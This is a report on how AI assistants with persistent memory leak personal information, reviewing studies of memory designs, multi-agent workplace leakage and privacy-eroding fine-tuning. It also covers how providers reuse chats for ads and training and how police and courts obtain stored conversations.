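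The researchers tested eight memory designs on the Enron mail and on two synthetic streams of about 4,000 messages each, one from a medical practice and one from a university registrar. On the synthetic streams, designs that searched broadly through a long history reached violation rates of about 0.3 to 0.5. A design limited to recent exchanges stayed mostly between 0.1 and 0.2, regardless of the length of the history. The Enron rates were lower but followed the same pattern. Designs that often retrieved summaries tended to do worse than those that retrieved the original text. Violation rates still rose as the history grew when the messages were shuffled, so the amount of stored content seems to matter more than its order.

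The 40 requests were a stress test, chosen because at least one memory design had failed on them in a pilot run, so the results don't estimate how often deployed assistants fail. On randomly chosen requests, the failure rate also rose as the history grew longer, but it started lower.

The AI judge also raised many false alarms. A human annotator checked 855 pairs of replies and confirmed only 81 of the 161 violations that the judge had attributed to memory, so Al-Tawaha and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound. They argue that the upward trend is real because the judge's errors do not depend on how much the agent has stored. That is plausible, but the judge wrongly flagged 16.5% of the safe replies written with memory and only 4.5% of those written without it, so its error rate might also depend somewhat on the amount stored.

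A second experiment avoided this problem because it needed no judge. It used OpenClaw and SecLaw, two platforms for agents that run on a user's computer with access to its files and passwords. The researchers replaced real credentials with unique strings and counted a violation whenever one appeared in the agent's replies, in files it wrote or in its logs. In each of 20 tests, the agent's memory held a note it had written earlier about a routine job, such as checking that a service was running. Following the note carelessly would expose a credential. The researchers varied only the amount of harmless, unrelated material around the note, up to 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

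Exposures rose with the amount of material in all seven combinations of model and platform. GPT-5.4's exposure rate levelled off at 0.10 on OpenClaw but reached 0.30 on SecLaw, though with 20 tests the difference is only about four failures. No agent warned that something was wrong. Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest that safety instructions lose influence as the input grows, and that routine talk about system settings makes credentials look ordinary. The experiment doesn't test these explanations directly, but it does suggest that removing sensitive notes is not enough, because a large stock of harmless ones can also make an agent less careful.

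### Catching a leak before the model writes

A system must retrieve the wrong item from memory before it can leak it, so software can check for problems before the model writes anything. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that compares the people and details in a request with those in the retrieved notes, and considers how old and how similar the notes are. If it predicts a violation, the system can remove the suspect notes, answer without memory or send the request for checking.

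The monitor's recall, the share of violations it caught, was 0.970 on the medical stream and 0.984 on the registrar's. Its F1 score, which also accounts for false alarms, was only 0.692 and 0.573. These figures imply that roughly 54% of its medical alarms and 40% of its registrar alarms were correct, so a system that discarded every flagged memory would often discard a useful one. An alarm counted as correct if it matched labels based on the AI judge, and the human annotator rejected many of those labels.

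The monitor is promising as an early warning, since a false alarm that triggers a second check does much less harm than a disclosure. The alarms would be more annoying if each one interrupted Ruth to ask for confirmation, and she might soon start approving the requests without reading them.

### When several people share an agent

A workplace assistant may serve a whole team, so information can reach the wrong colleague even if nobody outside the team sees it. Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues tested this in *PiSAs* (2026) with 265 synthetic workplace scenarios. They labelled each fact by whether the task required it and which team members were allowed to know it. To schedule a meeting, for example, the assistant may need to know that an employee is busy from ten to eleven, but not that she has a medical appointment.

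One study compared a single agent that could see everything with systems that gave each person a separate agent. Across eight models, the single agent picked up an average of 36.8% of the facts it should have left alone, counting a fact if it appeared in any of three runs. When separate agents passed messages directly to each other, the average fell to 19.0%. Some of the newest models still had high rates as single agents, including GPT-6 Astra at 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 40.3%. Both rates fell to about 12% or less with separate agents, but those agents also gathered fewer of the facts they needed. Fable's share of needed facts dropped from 98.7% to 67.5%.

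For the single agent, this figure describes what it gathered for its decision, which may differ from what it would have put in a final message. Gupta and colleagues chose to measure that stage because they couldn't otherwise distinguish a model that considered a private fact and dismissed it from one that disclosed it.

With GPT-5.6 Sol running the separate agents, adding both private and shared memory raised the share of needed facts they gathered by 14 to 25 percentage points. The agents also sent each other fewer messages because they could look things up. But the share of restricted facts that reached the wrong colleague rose from 14.9–28.0% to 35.6–50.0%, depending on how strongly the instructions stressed privacy. Checking only the agents' messages would have missed much of this exposure because it occurred in the shared store.

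The experiment also found that GPT-5.6 Sol, working as a single agent, was selective about which available facts it treated as relevant. It picked up 0.2% of the personal facts with no connection to the task, 35.7% of the private details attached to a fact it needed, and 42.9% of the facts that looked useful but should not have affected the decision. Ruth's diabetes carries this kind of risk because it has some bearing on meals, travel, working hours and insurance, so a model can mention it in many tasks where she would rather it didn't.

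Each scenario in the PiSAs benchmark covers a single task. As Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, the benchmark therefore measures whether information reaches the wrong person, but not whether an agent carries it into a later task.

### Training that makes a model less discreet

A model can also become less discreet when a developer trains it for something else. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several models, meaning they trained finished models further on a small set of examples. They wrote 3,000 office-assistant requests, each with two equally useful answers. In one set of answers, the assistant used any emails or files it could access, without asking the user, and in the other it asked first. Neither set contained an explicit privacy violation.

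They then tested the models on PrivacyLens, a benchmark of situations in which an agent must judge whether sharing something is appropriate. Accuracy fell by an average of 70.2% relative to the original models after training on the first set, and by less than 1.5% after training on the second. On CIMemories, training on the first set caused a smaller relative drop of 15%. The first set had in effect trained the models to treat access as permission, so some loss of discretion is unsurprising. It is more worrying that the habit spread so far beyond office work.

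Existing datasets had milder effects. Training on empathetic conversations cut PrivacyLens accuracy by 20% to 24%, and training on customer-support conversations cut it by 17% to 19%, while school maths problems made almost no difference. Scores on a test of harmful requests changed by at most 2% after the empathy and support training, so a company that relied on such a test would not notice that its model had become worse at protecting privacy.

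Goel and colleagues used GPT-3.5, several versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and a small Llama model, so newer models may be more robust. But if the effect persists, a provider could widen the reuse of its customers' information just by training a more proactive assistant. This would fit Koops's definition of function creep fairly well.

### Repairs to the memory and the model

The easiest repair changes only how the memory appears in the model's input. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a model sort each user's notes, without changing them, under headings such as health, employment and finance. The model could add headings, such as family, where needed. In PersistBench, the test they used, a leak occurs when a memory from one part of a user's life inappropriately influences an answer about another, even if only the user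 sees the answer.

Sorting memories under headings cut the leakage rate by an average of 8.8 percentage points across seven models, from a starting average of 56.2%. The models also became slightly better at using relevant memories. Headings are easy to add, but most of the leakage remains. They also work poorly for memories that belong in several categories, such as a diabetic's meal plan, which is about both food and health. A stricter retrieval rule, which admitted only memories very similar to the request, cut leakage to 24.4%, but the models then failed to use helpful memories in 71.3% of the cases that called for them, up from 23.3%.

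A more ambitious approach retrains the model. *It Takes Two* (2026) presents a method called SELFCI, whose training examples specify which facts a task needs and which the model should withhold. The model first writes a reason for each of these decisions. The method then uses the same model as two teachers, one that sees the reasons for sharing and one that sees the reasons for withholding. A student version, which sees neither set of reasons, writes an answer, and training adjusts its word choices towards those of both teachers by minimising

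$$\lambda D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \parallel \pi_{\text{share}}) + (1-\lambda) D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \parallel \pi_{\text{withhold}})$$

Here π is the student's probability for each possible next word, the other two terms are the teachers' probabilities, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The weight λ sets the balance between the teachers and is normally 0.5. If the teachers are held fixed, the best answer for the student is to favour words in proportion to

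$$\pi_{\text{share}}^{\lambda}\,\pi_{\text{withhold}}^{1-\lambda}$$

A word gets a high score only if both teachers assign it a reasonably high probability. This discourages the student from revealing everything and from being so cautious that it says nothing useful.

On CIMemories, a small Qwen3 model trained with SELFCI had a violation rate below 5% after 48 tasks, compared with about 26% for the original model. The gain was much smaller on PrivacyLens, where the agent uses tools in less familiar situations and the model's leakage fell from 56.6% to a still high 47.1%, with no loss of helpfulness. SELFCI seems to have taught the model something general about what to withhold.

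Tamber and colleagues based their training on the judgements of 599 people, who compared pairs of agents' messages, marked leaks and missing information, and explained their choices. During training, the researchers gave these comments to a judge model before it compared the trained model's new answers. This cut the leak rate of a small Nemotron model from 56.1% to 28.6%. The share of its answers with neither a leak nor an important omission rose from 19.1% to 32.6%.

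The improvement did not carry over to shared workplaces. When Gupta and colleagues ran this trained model as a single agent, it picked up 76.2% of the inappropriate facts, compared with 24.8% for the untreated GPT-5.6 Sol. They suggest that the trained model's small size explains the result, and this comparison is not evidence of how the same training would affect a large model. A filter outside the model worked better. It cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate to about 6%, but also lowered the share of needed facts it gathered from 97.0% to 77.9%.

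### Who decides what the model should withhold

Each of these training methods depends on decisions about which disclosures are appropriate. For SELFCI, those decisions were largely made by GPT-4, which generated the dataset its training examples come from. Tamber and colleagues found that 28 of the dataset's 729 rows list the same value as both something to share and something to withhold. In one row, about a hotel booking, the figure of 250 attendees is allowed as the number of participants but forbidden as a preparation note.

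Human annotators avoid some of these absurdities, but they disagree too. In Tamber and colleagues' study, pairs of annotators agreed 78.4% of the time on whether a message leaked information. The annotators came from more than 20 countries, but all were fluent in English, and Tamber and colleagues warn that the results may underweight the expectations of people from other backgrounds. They also note that combining annotators' preferences into one reward can hide legitimate disagreement.

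A general rule also cannot account for what only Ruth knows. If she told her manager about her diabetes years ago, leaving it out of a message about meal breaks would be unhelpful. Her sister may have told only Ruth about the miscarriage. A trained model starts by guessing what people in similar settings usually expect. Asking Ruth would often settle what to share, although she cannot speak for her sister.

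The developer also decides how to trade privacy against usefulness. In SELFCI, a higher λ makes the model more likely to share information. Choosing λ is partly a policy decision about other people's information, even though it looks like a technical setting, and users would have no obvious way to find out which value a provider had chosen.

### Misplaced disclosure and surveillance

In all these experiments, an agent succeeds if it keeps a fact from the wrong recipient or out of the wrong answer. The experiments don't test whether the provider itself should hold that fact, and Gupta and colleagues explicitly assume that their single agent is trustworthy. Ruth's assistant could therefore score perfectly while its provider used her diabetes note to choose advertisements or gave it to a court. Better judgement in the model would not prevent this, because a company can search its database for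 users with diabetes without using the model.

High leakage rates are not evidence of surveillance, because nobody in these scenarios is trying to monitor or profile anyone, and the recipient may not even want the information.

An accidental disclosure can still make surveillance easier. Once the diabetes clinic is in a work calendar or a team's shared memory, a manager looking for reasons to refuse a promotion can find it. The shared-memory results from PiSAs show information collecting where colleagues' agents can read it. To learn whether employers search such stores, researchers would need access logs and company policies from real workplaces.

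## How providers reuse conversations and memories for advertising and training

Providers also deliberately reuse people's conversations to choose advertisements and train models, and they usually announce this or state it in a policy. OpenAI's record is the most detailed because ChatGPT went from showing no ads to showing them in 89 countries in just over eight months.

### How advertising in ChatGPT grew

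According to Fastline Marketing Group's *A factual, non-commercial guide for marketers and business owners*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once described advertising as a potential "last resort". On 16 January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that it would soon test ads in the United States on its free plan and on Go, which cost $8 a month. An ad would appear below an answer when a product was relevant to the current conversation. OpenAI promised that ads would not influence answers, that conversations would stay private from advertisers, and that users could turn off personalisation.

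By the time the test began on 9 February, OpenAI was describing a wider set of inputs. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), it matched ads to the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and interactions with ads. For example, someone looking for recipes might see an ad for meal kits. An attentive reader of the January post could have guessed that OpenAI would use more than the current chat, since there would otherwise be little personalisation to turn off, but OpenAI had not said so explicitly.

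In spring, OpenAI's advertising business began to use data from outside ChatGPT. The Keyword reported that, under OpenAI's US privacy policy of 30 April, advertisers send OpenAI purchase data so that it can measure whether ads work, and OpenAI sends cookie and device identifiers to marketing partners. OpenAI turned marketing cookies on by default for free users, who can opt out. OpenAI says it shares a little information with partners so that it can advertise its products on other companies' sites, for instance by promoting the Pro plan to free users.

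In May OpenAI opened a self-service tool for buying ads, and in August it launched ads in Britain, Japan, Brazil and other countries. Euronews' *ChatGPT to start showing ads across Europe next week* (2026) dates the wider European launch to the last week of August. By the end of August, ad revenue was running at $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

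In October, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced picture ads, which the company would first test while ChatGPT generates an image for the user. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) adds that OpenAI made it easier for advertisers to send purchase data from their existing systems. On 21 October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported over 100,000 advertisers so far.

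### Whether ads use past chats and memories

Whether ChatGPT uses past chats to choose ads depends on where the user lives and which settings are on, so two reports from the European launch that seem to contradict each other are both right. Pogorelec (2026) wrote in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* that ChatGPT's memories of earlier chats played no part in choosing ads, "at least not yet". On the same day, Cornelißen (2026) pointed out in *ChatGPT-Werbung* that OpenAI's new EU privacy policy explicitly allows the use of past chats. The table combines the EU policy with *Ads in ChatGPT*, an OpenAI help page from October. The European Economic Area (EEA) is the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein.

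| Account | Current chat | Past chats and memories |
|---|---|---|
| Free or Go outside the EEA and Switzerland, personalisation on | Used | Used, unless the user turns off a separate switch for them |
| The same, personalisation off | Used, with basics such as general location | Not used |
| Free or Go in the EEA or Switzerland | Used, with location, time of day and device type | Not used at launch; later only if the user opts in |
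| Free plan in its ad-free mode | No ads | No ads |
| Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Edu | No ads | No ads |

OpenAI had told European users to expect a prompt asking whether they wanted personalised ads, while its help page said that such ads were not yet available there. PPC Land reads these as two descriptions of the same sequence, in which generic ads come first and the prompt comes later. (The two kinds of ad also rest on different legal grounds, consent for personalised ads and the company's "legitimate interest" for generic ones.)

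OpenAI does not place ads near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics, but its help page does not rule out using a health memory to select an ad shown elsewhere. A user might see no ads while discussing insulin and then see one for sugar-free snacks under a recipe. A researcher could test for this by comparing the ads shown to accounts that differ only in whether ChatGPT remembers a diagnosis.

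### What advertisers receive and what they supply

Advertisers receive totals, such as the number of views and clicks. According to OpenAI, they never receive a user's chats, memories, name, email address, precise location or IP address. Ad buyers' complaints support this. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT advertisers push for prompt-level reporting and stronger placement insights* quotes one buyer who told Adweek that buyers "can't see exactly what users are asking" when their ads appear. In an interview in AI Ad Economy's *OpenAI is Opening the Window on Its Ad Ambitions*, OpenAI's head of monetisation said the company matches ads to conversations itself because it doesn't share the conversations.

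Advertisers can still influence who sees an ad by writing "context hints" about the conversations in which their product may be relevant (Cox, 2026, *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts*). The news site 404 Media bought two ads to find out how this works. It asked to reach people discussing privacy or current AI topics, and used the ads to tell them that OpenAI hires humans to read users' chats.

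Hints influence ad matching without determining it, but they could reveal a little about anyone who responds to an ad. If a shop's only hint is low-sugar cooking, and Ruth clicks its ad and places an order, the shop has her name and a rough idea of what she was discussing.

An advertiser can also upload a list of email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising identifiers, which OpenAI compares with its users' details. The advertiser needs at least 25,000 matches to aim ads at the people on the list. A list with fewer matches can only be used to exclude people from an ad's audience. OpenAI told 404 Media that it usually deletes the files within 24 hours, and Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ad Targeting by Email and Phone Number* (2026) quotes OpenAI's assurance that advertisers cannot see which individuals matched. The minimum makes it hard to single out one person, but some users will see ads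 because a company they once dealt with uploaded their details, rather than because of anything they told ChatGPT.

OpenAI also receives data from advertisers' websites. Advertisers can install a pixel, a small piece of code that reports what visitors do, so that OpenAI can tell whether someone who saw an ad went on to buy. In *ChatGPT now knows what you do on other websites via ad collector*, Buchodi (2026) found that ChatGPT on a phone creates an identifier tied to the user's account and stores it in a cookie. When the user later opens a page with the pixel, the browser sends OpenAI the identifier and details of the page, such as the product on view. Buchodi counted 936 advertisers' pixels across 1,029 web addresses.

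This test shows that OpenAI can link someone's browsing on those sites to a ChatGPT account, but not what the company does with the link. The record Buchodi captured also showed that the user had allowed analytics, so OpenAI may treat people who refuse differently. Cornelißen reports that the EU policy lets OpenAI use information from advertisers and data partners, including purchases, to make ads more relevant. That is hard to reconcile with the help page, which describes ads as using "information that stays within ChatGPT".

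### Meta and Google

Meta went further than OpenAI by announcing in October 2025 that, from 16 December, it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to personalise posts and ads on Facebook and Instagram. Someone who chatted about hiking might see ads for boots. People could opt out only by not using the assistant, though the change did not apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea at first. Meta went less far than OpenAI in another respect, saying it would not use conversations about health, religion, politics, sexual orientation and some other sensitive subjects to show people ads. This restricts how the information is used, wherever the ad appears, so it would protect the information about Ruth's diabetes better than a rule about ad placement.

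In January 2026, Google launched Personal Intelligence, a feature that connects Gemini to a user's other Google data. Google said at the time that it did not train Gemini directly on users' Gmail inboxes or photo libraries. It did train on some prompts and answers, after taking steps to filter or obscure personal data. An answer can repeat the contents of an email, so the protection for connected data depends partly on how well those steps work. That same month, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that Google had no plans for ads in the Gemini app at the moment, which is weaker than a promise not to introduce them.

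### Training on chats and human review

For years, OpenAI has trained its models on consumer chats unless the user turns this off. Anthropic used to present its policy of not training on consumer chats by default as a reason to trust Claude, but dropped that policy in August 2025. It asked consumer users to choose whether it could train on their new and resumed chats, with the switch set to yes by default. If they agreed, Anthropic could keep the data for five years instead of 30 days. Users who change their minds can keep later chats out of future training, but cannot remove what existing models have already learned.

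Providers can also have people read chats to improve their models. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, used leaked documents and real prompts to report that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to rate ChatGPT's replies, and that they sometimes see whole conversations. The work has a clear benefit, since the contractors teach ChatGPT to flatter users less and not to present itself as human. They do not see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but it acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. Even without a name, a user may be identifiable if she has mentioned her employer, her sister and her clinic in the same chat.

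Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it uses human review too. Google has long warned users in its Gemini privacy notice not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. A person who works with the ChatGPT prompts doubted that users know contractors read them. This is one insider's impression, but Google's warning suggests that the company also didn't expect users to assume that people might read their conversations.

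In *Thele v. Google*, a proposed class action filed in California in November 2025, the plaintiff alleges that Google turned on Gemini in Gmail, Chat and Meet without users' consent and so gained access to their private communications. Google responded to similar claims online that month by saying it had not changed anyone's settings and did not use Gmail content to train Gemini. The complaint alone does not establish that Google read or reused anyone's mail.

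### Which changes count as function creep

Koops's definition of function creep requires a change in kind that people barely perceive. The table breaks this into more practical tests. The last column is a judgement, because none of these companies asked people what they expected when they typed.

| Change | Announced? | Agreed to? | Reversible? | Expected by users? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT ads based on the current chat | Yes, before launch | No opt-in, but an ad-free mode exists | Yes, for future chats | Plausibly, on a free service |
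| ChatGPT ads based on past chats and memories | Yes, at launch | An off switch; an opt-in planned for the EEA | Yes, for future ads | Unlikely for chats that predate the ads |
| Linking ChatGPT accounts to purchases and uploaded lists | Mainly in policies and guides for advertisers | Partly, through cookie settings | Only partly | Unlikely |
| Meta's use of AI chats for ads | Yes, eleven weeks ahead | No | No, except by avoiding the assistant | Perhaps, on services that ads already fund |
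| Anthropic's training on consumer chats | Yes | Yes, with the switch preset to yes | Not for models already trained | No, for people who joined under the old policy |
| Contractors reading ChatGPT chats | Cox's details came from a leak | Unclear | No, once someone has read the chat | Probably not |

The gradual widening of the data behind ChatGPT's ads fits Koops's sense of function creep better than the launch of the ads, which was too conspicuous to qualify. OpenAI first described ads that depended on one conversation, then added past chats, then purchases on other sites and lists that advertisers upload. Each step is ordinary for an advertising platform. Together, they mean that a memory feature built to give Ruth better answers can also help sell her things, and that her account can collect information she never gave the assistant. An attentive user could have followed most of these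 steps because OpenAI published them, but some of the details were in pages written for advertisers.

OpenAI's main defence is that ads pay for free access. Fastline puts the share of users without a subscription at 94–95%, and many of them presumably could not or would not pay. Free users can also refuse ads if they accept fewer messages and lose some tools, including image generation. OpenAI reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed them, but it took these measurements itself while the test was still small.

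Critics doubt that the limits will hold once OpenAI depends on advertising income. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* connects the reversal on ads to internal projections of a $14 billion loss, and argues that technology companies have often let advertising revenue override ethics. At an annual rate of $1 billion, ad revenue is still less than a dollar a year for each of ChatGPT's weekly users, although many of them pay for a plan without ads or live where ads had not yet launched. AdExchanger reports that OpenAI has told investors to expect $100 billion in revenue within four years, so it will be under pressure to earn more from each user.

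The need to fund free access justifies showing ads better than it justifies using memories to choose them. Generic ads also earn money, and OpenAI launched ads in the EEA with only that kind. If they cover a reasonable share of the cost of free accounts there, OpenAI will need another reason to use people's past conversations to choose ads elsewhere. Its case is stronger if generic ads earn much less than personalised ones, and it could publish the difference so that users know how much revenue the use of their memories adds.

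## How police, courts and employers obtain what agents store

Outsiders can also obtain the conversations and memories that providers keep for their own purposes. In *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, Riana Pfefferkorn (2025) says of user data, "if you keep it, they will come". A company that stores readable records about its users will eventually receive a government request for some of them, and more detailed records are more useful to investigators.

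### What each legal demand can reach

OpenAI has a published policy for government requests (OpenAI, 2026) and separate rules for private litigants (OpenAI, 2026). The table shows what they require for users in the United States.

| Route | What the requester needs | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena or court order | A valid demand that identifies the account | Name, email address, payment details and transaction history |
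| Search warrant | A valid warrant for specified records | Prompts, answers and files |
| Emergency request | A reason why waiting for legal process could lead to death or serious injury | Whatever OpenAI believes is necessary to prevent the harm |
| Preservation request | A valid request under federal law | Nothing at first, but OpenAI keeps the data for 90 days, with a possible 90-day extension, while investigators seek a warrant |
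| Civil subpoena | A demand that a California court has issued or recognised | Whatever the law lets OpenAI give a private litigant |

OpenAI notifies users before it discloses their data to a government, unless the law forbids notice or exceptional circumstances, such as a danger to someone, make notice unwise. Its Irish subsidiary provides the service in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. To get data from the subsidiary, Irish police need a judicially authorised order, even for account details, and police elsewhere usually have to go through the Irish legal system.

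OpenAI defines content as text or files that go into or come out of its services. The definition doesn't mention memories, but a saved note is text the model wrote, so a warrant for Ruth's account would very probably cover the note "User has diabetes". An investigator might be more interested in a memory summary than in the chats behind it, because the summary condenses months of conversation into a minute's reading.

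If the assistant once opened a letter from Ruth's clinic through a connector and the provider stored the text with the chat, a warrant served on the provider could reach that copy. For letters the assistant never opened, police would presumably have to go to Google. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) summarises a discussion in which the technologist Matt O'Shaughnessy similarly said that connected agents may see private messages, browsing history and login credentials, but that governments can get only what the company has kept and can link to a user. Even so, one demand to an assistant's provider could produce pieces of someone's mail, calendar and work files together.

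### Whether police must get a warrant

Company policies can change, but Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that the law also requires a warrant for chats. The Stored Communications Act, a federal law on data held by online services, protects the contents of electronic communications. For over 20 years, courts have accepted that what people send to a website can qualify as such a communication, even though a computer receives it. The first known federal warrant to OpenAI cited the Act, which suggests that the government agrees, although Pfefferkorn acknowledges that the federal agent may have copied the wording from a template. The FBI also used a warrant to get a suspect's prompts from xAI, whose policy also mentions subpoenas and court orders.

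The Constitution's Fourth Amendment, which restricts unreasonable searches, may give stronger protection, but under the third-party doctrine people can lose that protection for information they hand to a company. In June 2026 the Supreme Court refused to apply that doctrine to Google's records of a bank robber's location. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that six of the nine justices agreed that people keep their expectation of privacy even when they opt in to Google's location history.

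That case, *Chatrie v. United States*, does not address AI. Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, think its reasoning also applies to AI chats, because the Court compared location history to emails and calendars that people regard as their own even on Google's servers. But they warn lawyers not to rely on it alone, because a chat log doesn't record someone's movements. They would combine it with a 2010 appeals court ruling that police need a warrant for the contents of stored email. The Supreme Court has not yet decided whether prompts get the same protection.

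Agents could make the argument harder to win. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* reports a panel's warning that a court might find no reasonable expectation of privacy when someone uses layered agents or outside plug-ins, because so many companies may have access to the data. If so, connecting a mailbox would make Ruth's records both more revealing and less protected.

Investigators with a warrant can still obtain chats. In *United States v. Kim*, a Manhattan judge refused in June 2026 to block a warrant for the ChatGPT records of a man charged with securities fraud. The defendant had used AI tools to research his case, and the judge left him free to claim legal privilege over particular items later. In another Manhattan case, a judge held that attorney-client privilege did not cover a defendant's conversations with Claude. Police may not need to ask the provider for chats, since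 they often find them by searching a phone, according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected*.

### How often governments ask

The table combines OpenAI's half-yearly reports with the 2026 totals from its *Trust & transparency*. The last column counts the accounts whose data OpenAI disclosed in response to requests for content.

| Period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests | Accounts disclosed (content requests) |
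|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 29 | 8 | 0 | 11 |
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 | 17 |
| January–June 2025 | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 | 84 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 | Not stated |

Up to late 2025, requests grew roughly in line with the number of users. Content requests rose about ninefold and non-content requests nearly eightfold from the first half of 2024 to the second half of 2025. Weekly ChatGPT users grew from 100 million in 2023 to over 800 million in October 2025, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025).

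Since then, requests have grown faster than users. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, about 50% more than 11 months earlier. Between the last two periods in the table, content requests nearly doubled and non-content requests almost tripled. Pfefferkorn had predicted such a rise, because other agencies start asking once they learn that a company can provide useful records. Requests are still rare relative to the number of users. With about a billion users, 146 content requests in six months is roughly one for every seven million people.

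In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 content requests but only one of ten emergency requests. Emergency requests need no court approval, so the low figure is mildly reassuring, though the report doesn't explain why the other nine failed.

OpenAI's counts of government requests don't show which crimes police were investigating, how much of an account the company handed over, or whether that included memories or mail from a connector. They exclude civil subpoenas, phone searches and OpenAI's own referrals to police. US national security demands appear only as a range, 0–249 for the second half of 2025. OpenAI also made 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, as part of its work against child sexual exploitation. The total number of government requests therefore greatly understates how often data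 about users leaves the company.

Anthropic's figures are much lower. It received no government requests in the first half of 2025. In the second half, it received two requests for content, covering eight accounts, and provided data for both. It also received 20 non-content requests and provided data for seven. Seven preservation requests covered 29 accounts, some of which may also be counted in the other requests. The report for that half was still the newest on Anthropic's transparency page as of 23 July 2026, so it's too early to tell whether Anthropic has seen the same jump as OpenAI in 2026.

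### Searching for whoever typed a prompt

Police usually ask for a known suspect's records. In a reverse request, they ask for the identity of anyone whose records match a description. Police have used such requests to ask Google for everyone who searched for certain words, or whose phone was in a certain area at a certain time. The equivalent for a chatbot is a demand to identify whoever typed a given prompt, which Pfefferkorn calls a reverse prompt warrant.

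The first known federal warrant to OpenAI for user data, which became public in October 2025, was narrow because it sought a single account. Homeland Security investigators wanted to identify the administrator of several dark-web sites that hosted child sexual abuse material. The administrator had told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and shared two prompts, with all or part of the replies. The government asked OpenAI to identify the account that had entered those prompts and provide its owner's name, payment data and other conversations. OpenAI supplied a spreadsheet, and the government arrested a suspect.

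Pfefferkorn considers this warrant properly scoped. It sought one person, whom the evidence already tied to the crime, and the long, distinctive replies made a mistaken match very unlikely. By contrast, a warrant for everyone who googled the address of a burned building could identify the arsonist, but also a party guest or someone delivering a pizza.

The same search could cover many more people. If one user in a million had typed some phrase, a search of a billion users' chats would return a thousand accounts, and at most a few would belong to suspects. OpenAI's policy requires a request to "unambiguously identify" the accounts it concerns, which ought to rule out such a search. But Pfefferkorn points out that a company able to find one account from a prompt can probably list all the accounts that match another prompt. Memories might make this easier, because a search for notes that mention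 diabetes would find people who had described the illness in different words.

Demand for the data agents store could grow quickly, as Google's experience with geofence warrants suggests. Police use these warrants to get data on every phone in an area. After Google began complying with them, they grew to more than a quarter of all the US warrants it received. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer answer them.

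*Chatrie* didn't settle whether geofence warrants are lawful. The Supreme Court held that getting the data was a search, but sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether the warrant in the case was reasonable, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026). A federal appeals court ruled against geofence warrants in 2024, and Colorado's supreme court said in 2023 that judges must examine warrants for search histories with particular care because they affect free expression. Suarez and Mieczkowski think the free-expression argument is stronger for prompts, in which people reason at length instead of typing a few words.

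### The order to keep deleted chats

Private litigants can also obtain chatbot conversations. A teenager sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube in 2023, alleging that their platforms had harmed his mental health. The companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, which included a question about a comment his father had made on a possible settlement. TechSpot reports that a Washington Post review found chatbot conversations in 12 public court cases over two years, and that the true number is probably higher because much evidence never becomes public.

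People in a lawsuit normally request records from each other, and OpenAI may object to a subpoena from someone who hasn't asked the other side first. The teenager had chosen to sue, but the copyright case that The New York Times brought against OpenAI in late 2023 affected the chats of millions of people who had no part in it.

The newspapers wanted evidence that ChatGPT reproduced their articles. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve its output logs, including user-deleted chats that it would normally erase after 30 days. According to The Decoder, the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, but not Enterprise or Edu. It also covered developers who had no zero-retention agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI called the order an overreach, but Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports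 that he reasoned some users might delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

The order created a new store of data, much as retention laws did for telecom records, but it came from one judge in a single lawsuit. OpenAI said it kept the data in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could access, and only to meet legal obligations. If Ruth had deleted her chat about diabetes that summer, OpenAI would still have kept it because of newspapers' dispute over their articles.

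On 9 October, Wang ordered an end to OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs, effective 26 September. The logs already saved remained available for the case. OpenAI also still had to keep data from accounts that the Times had flagged (Willison, 2025).

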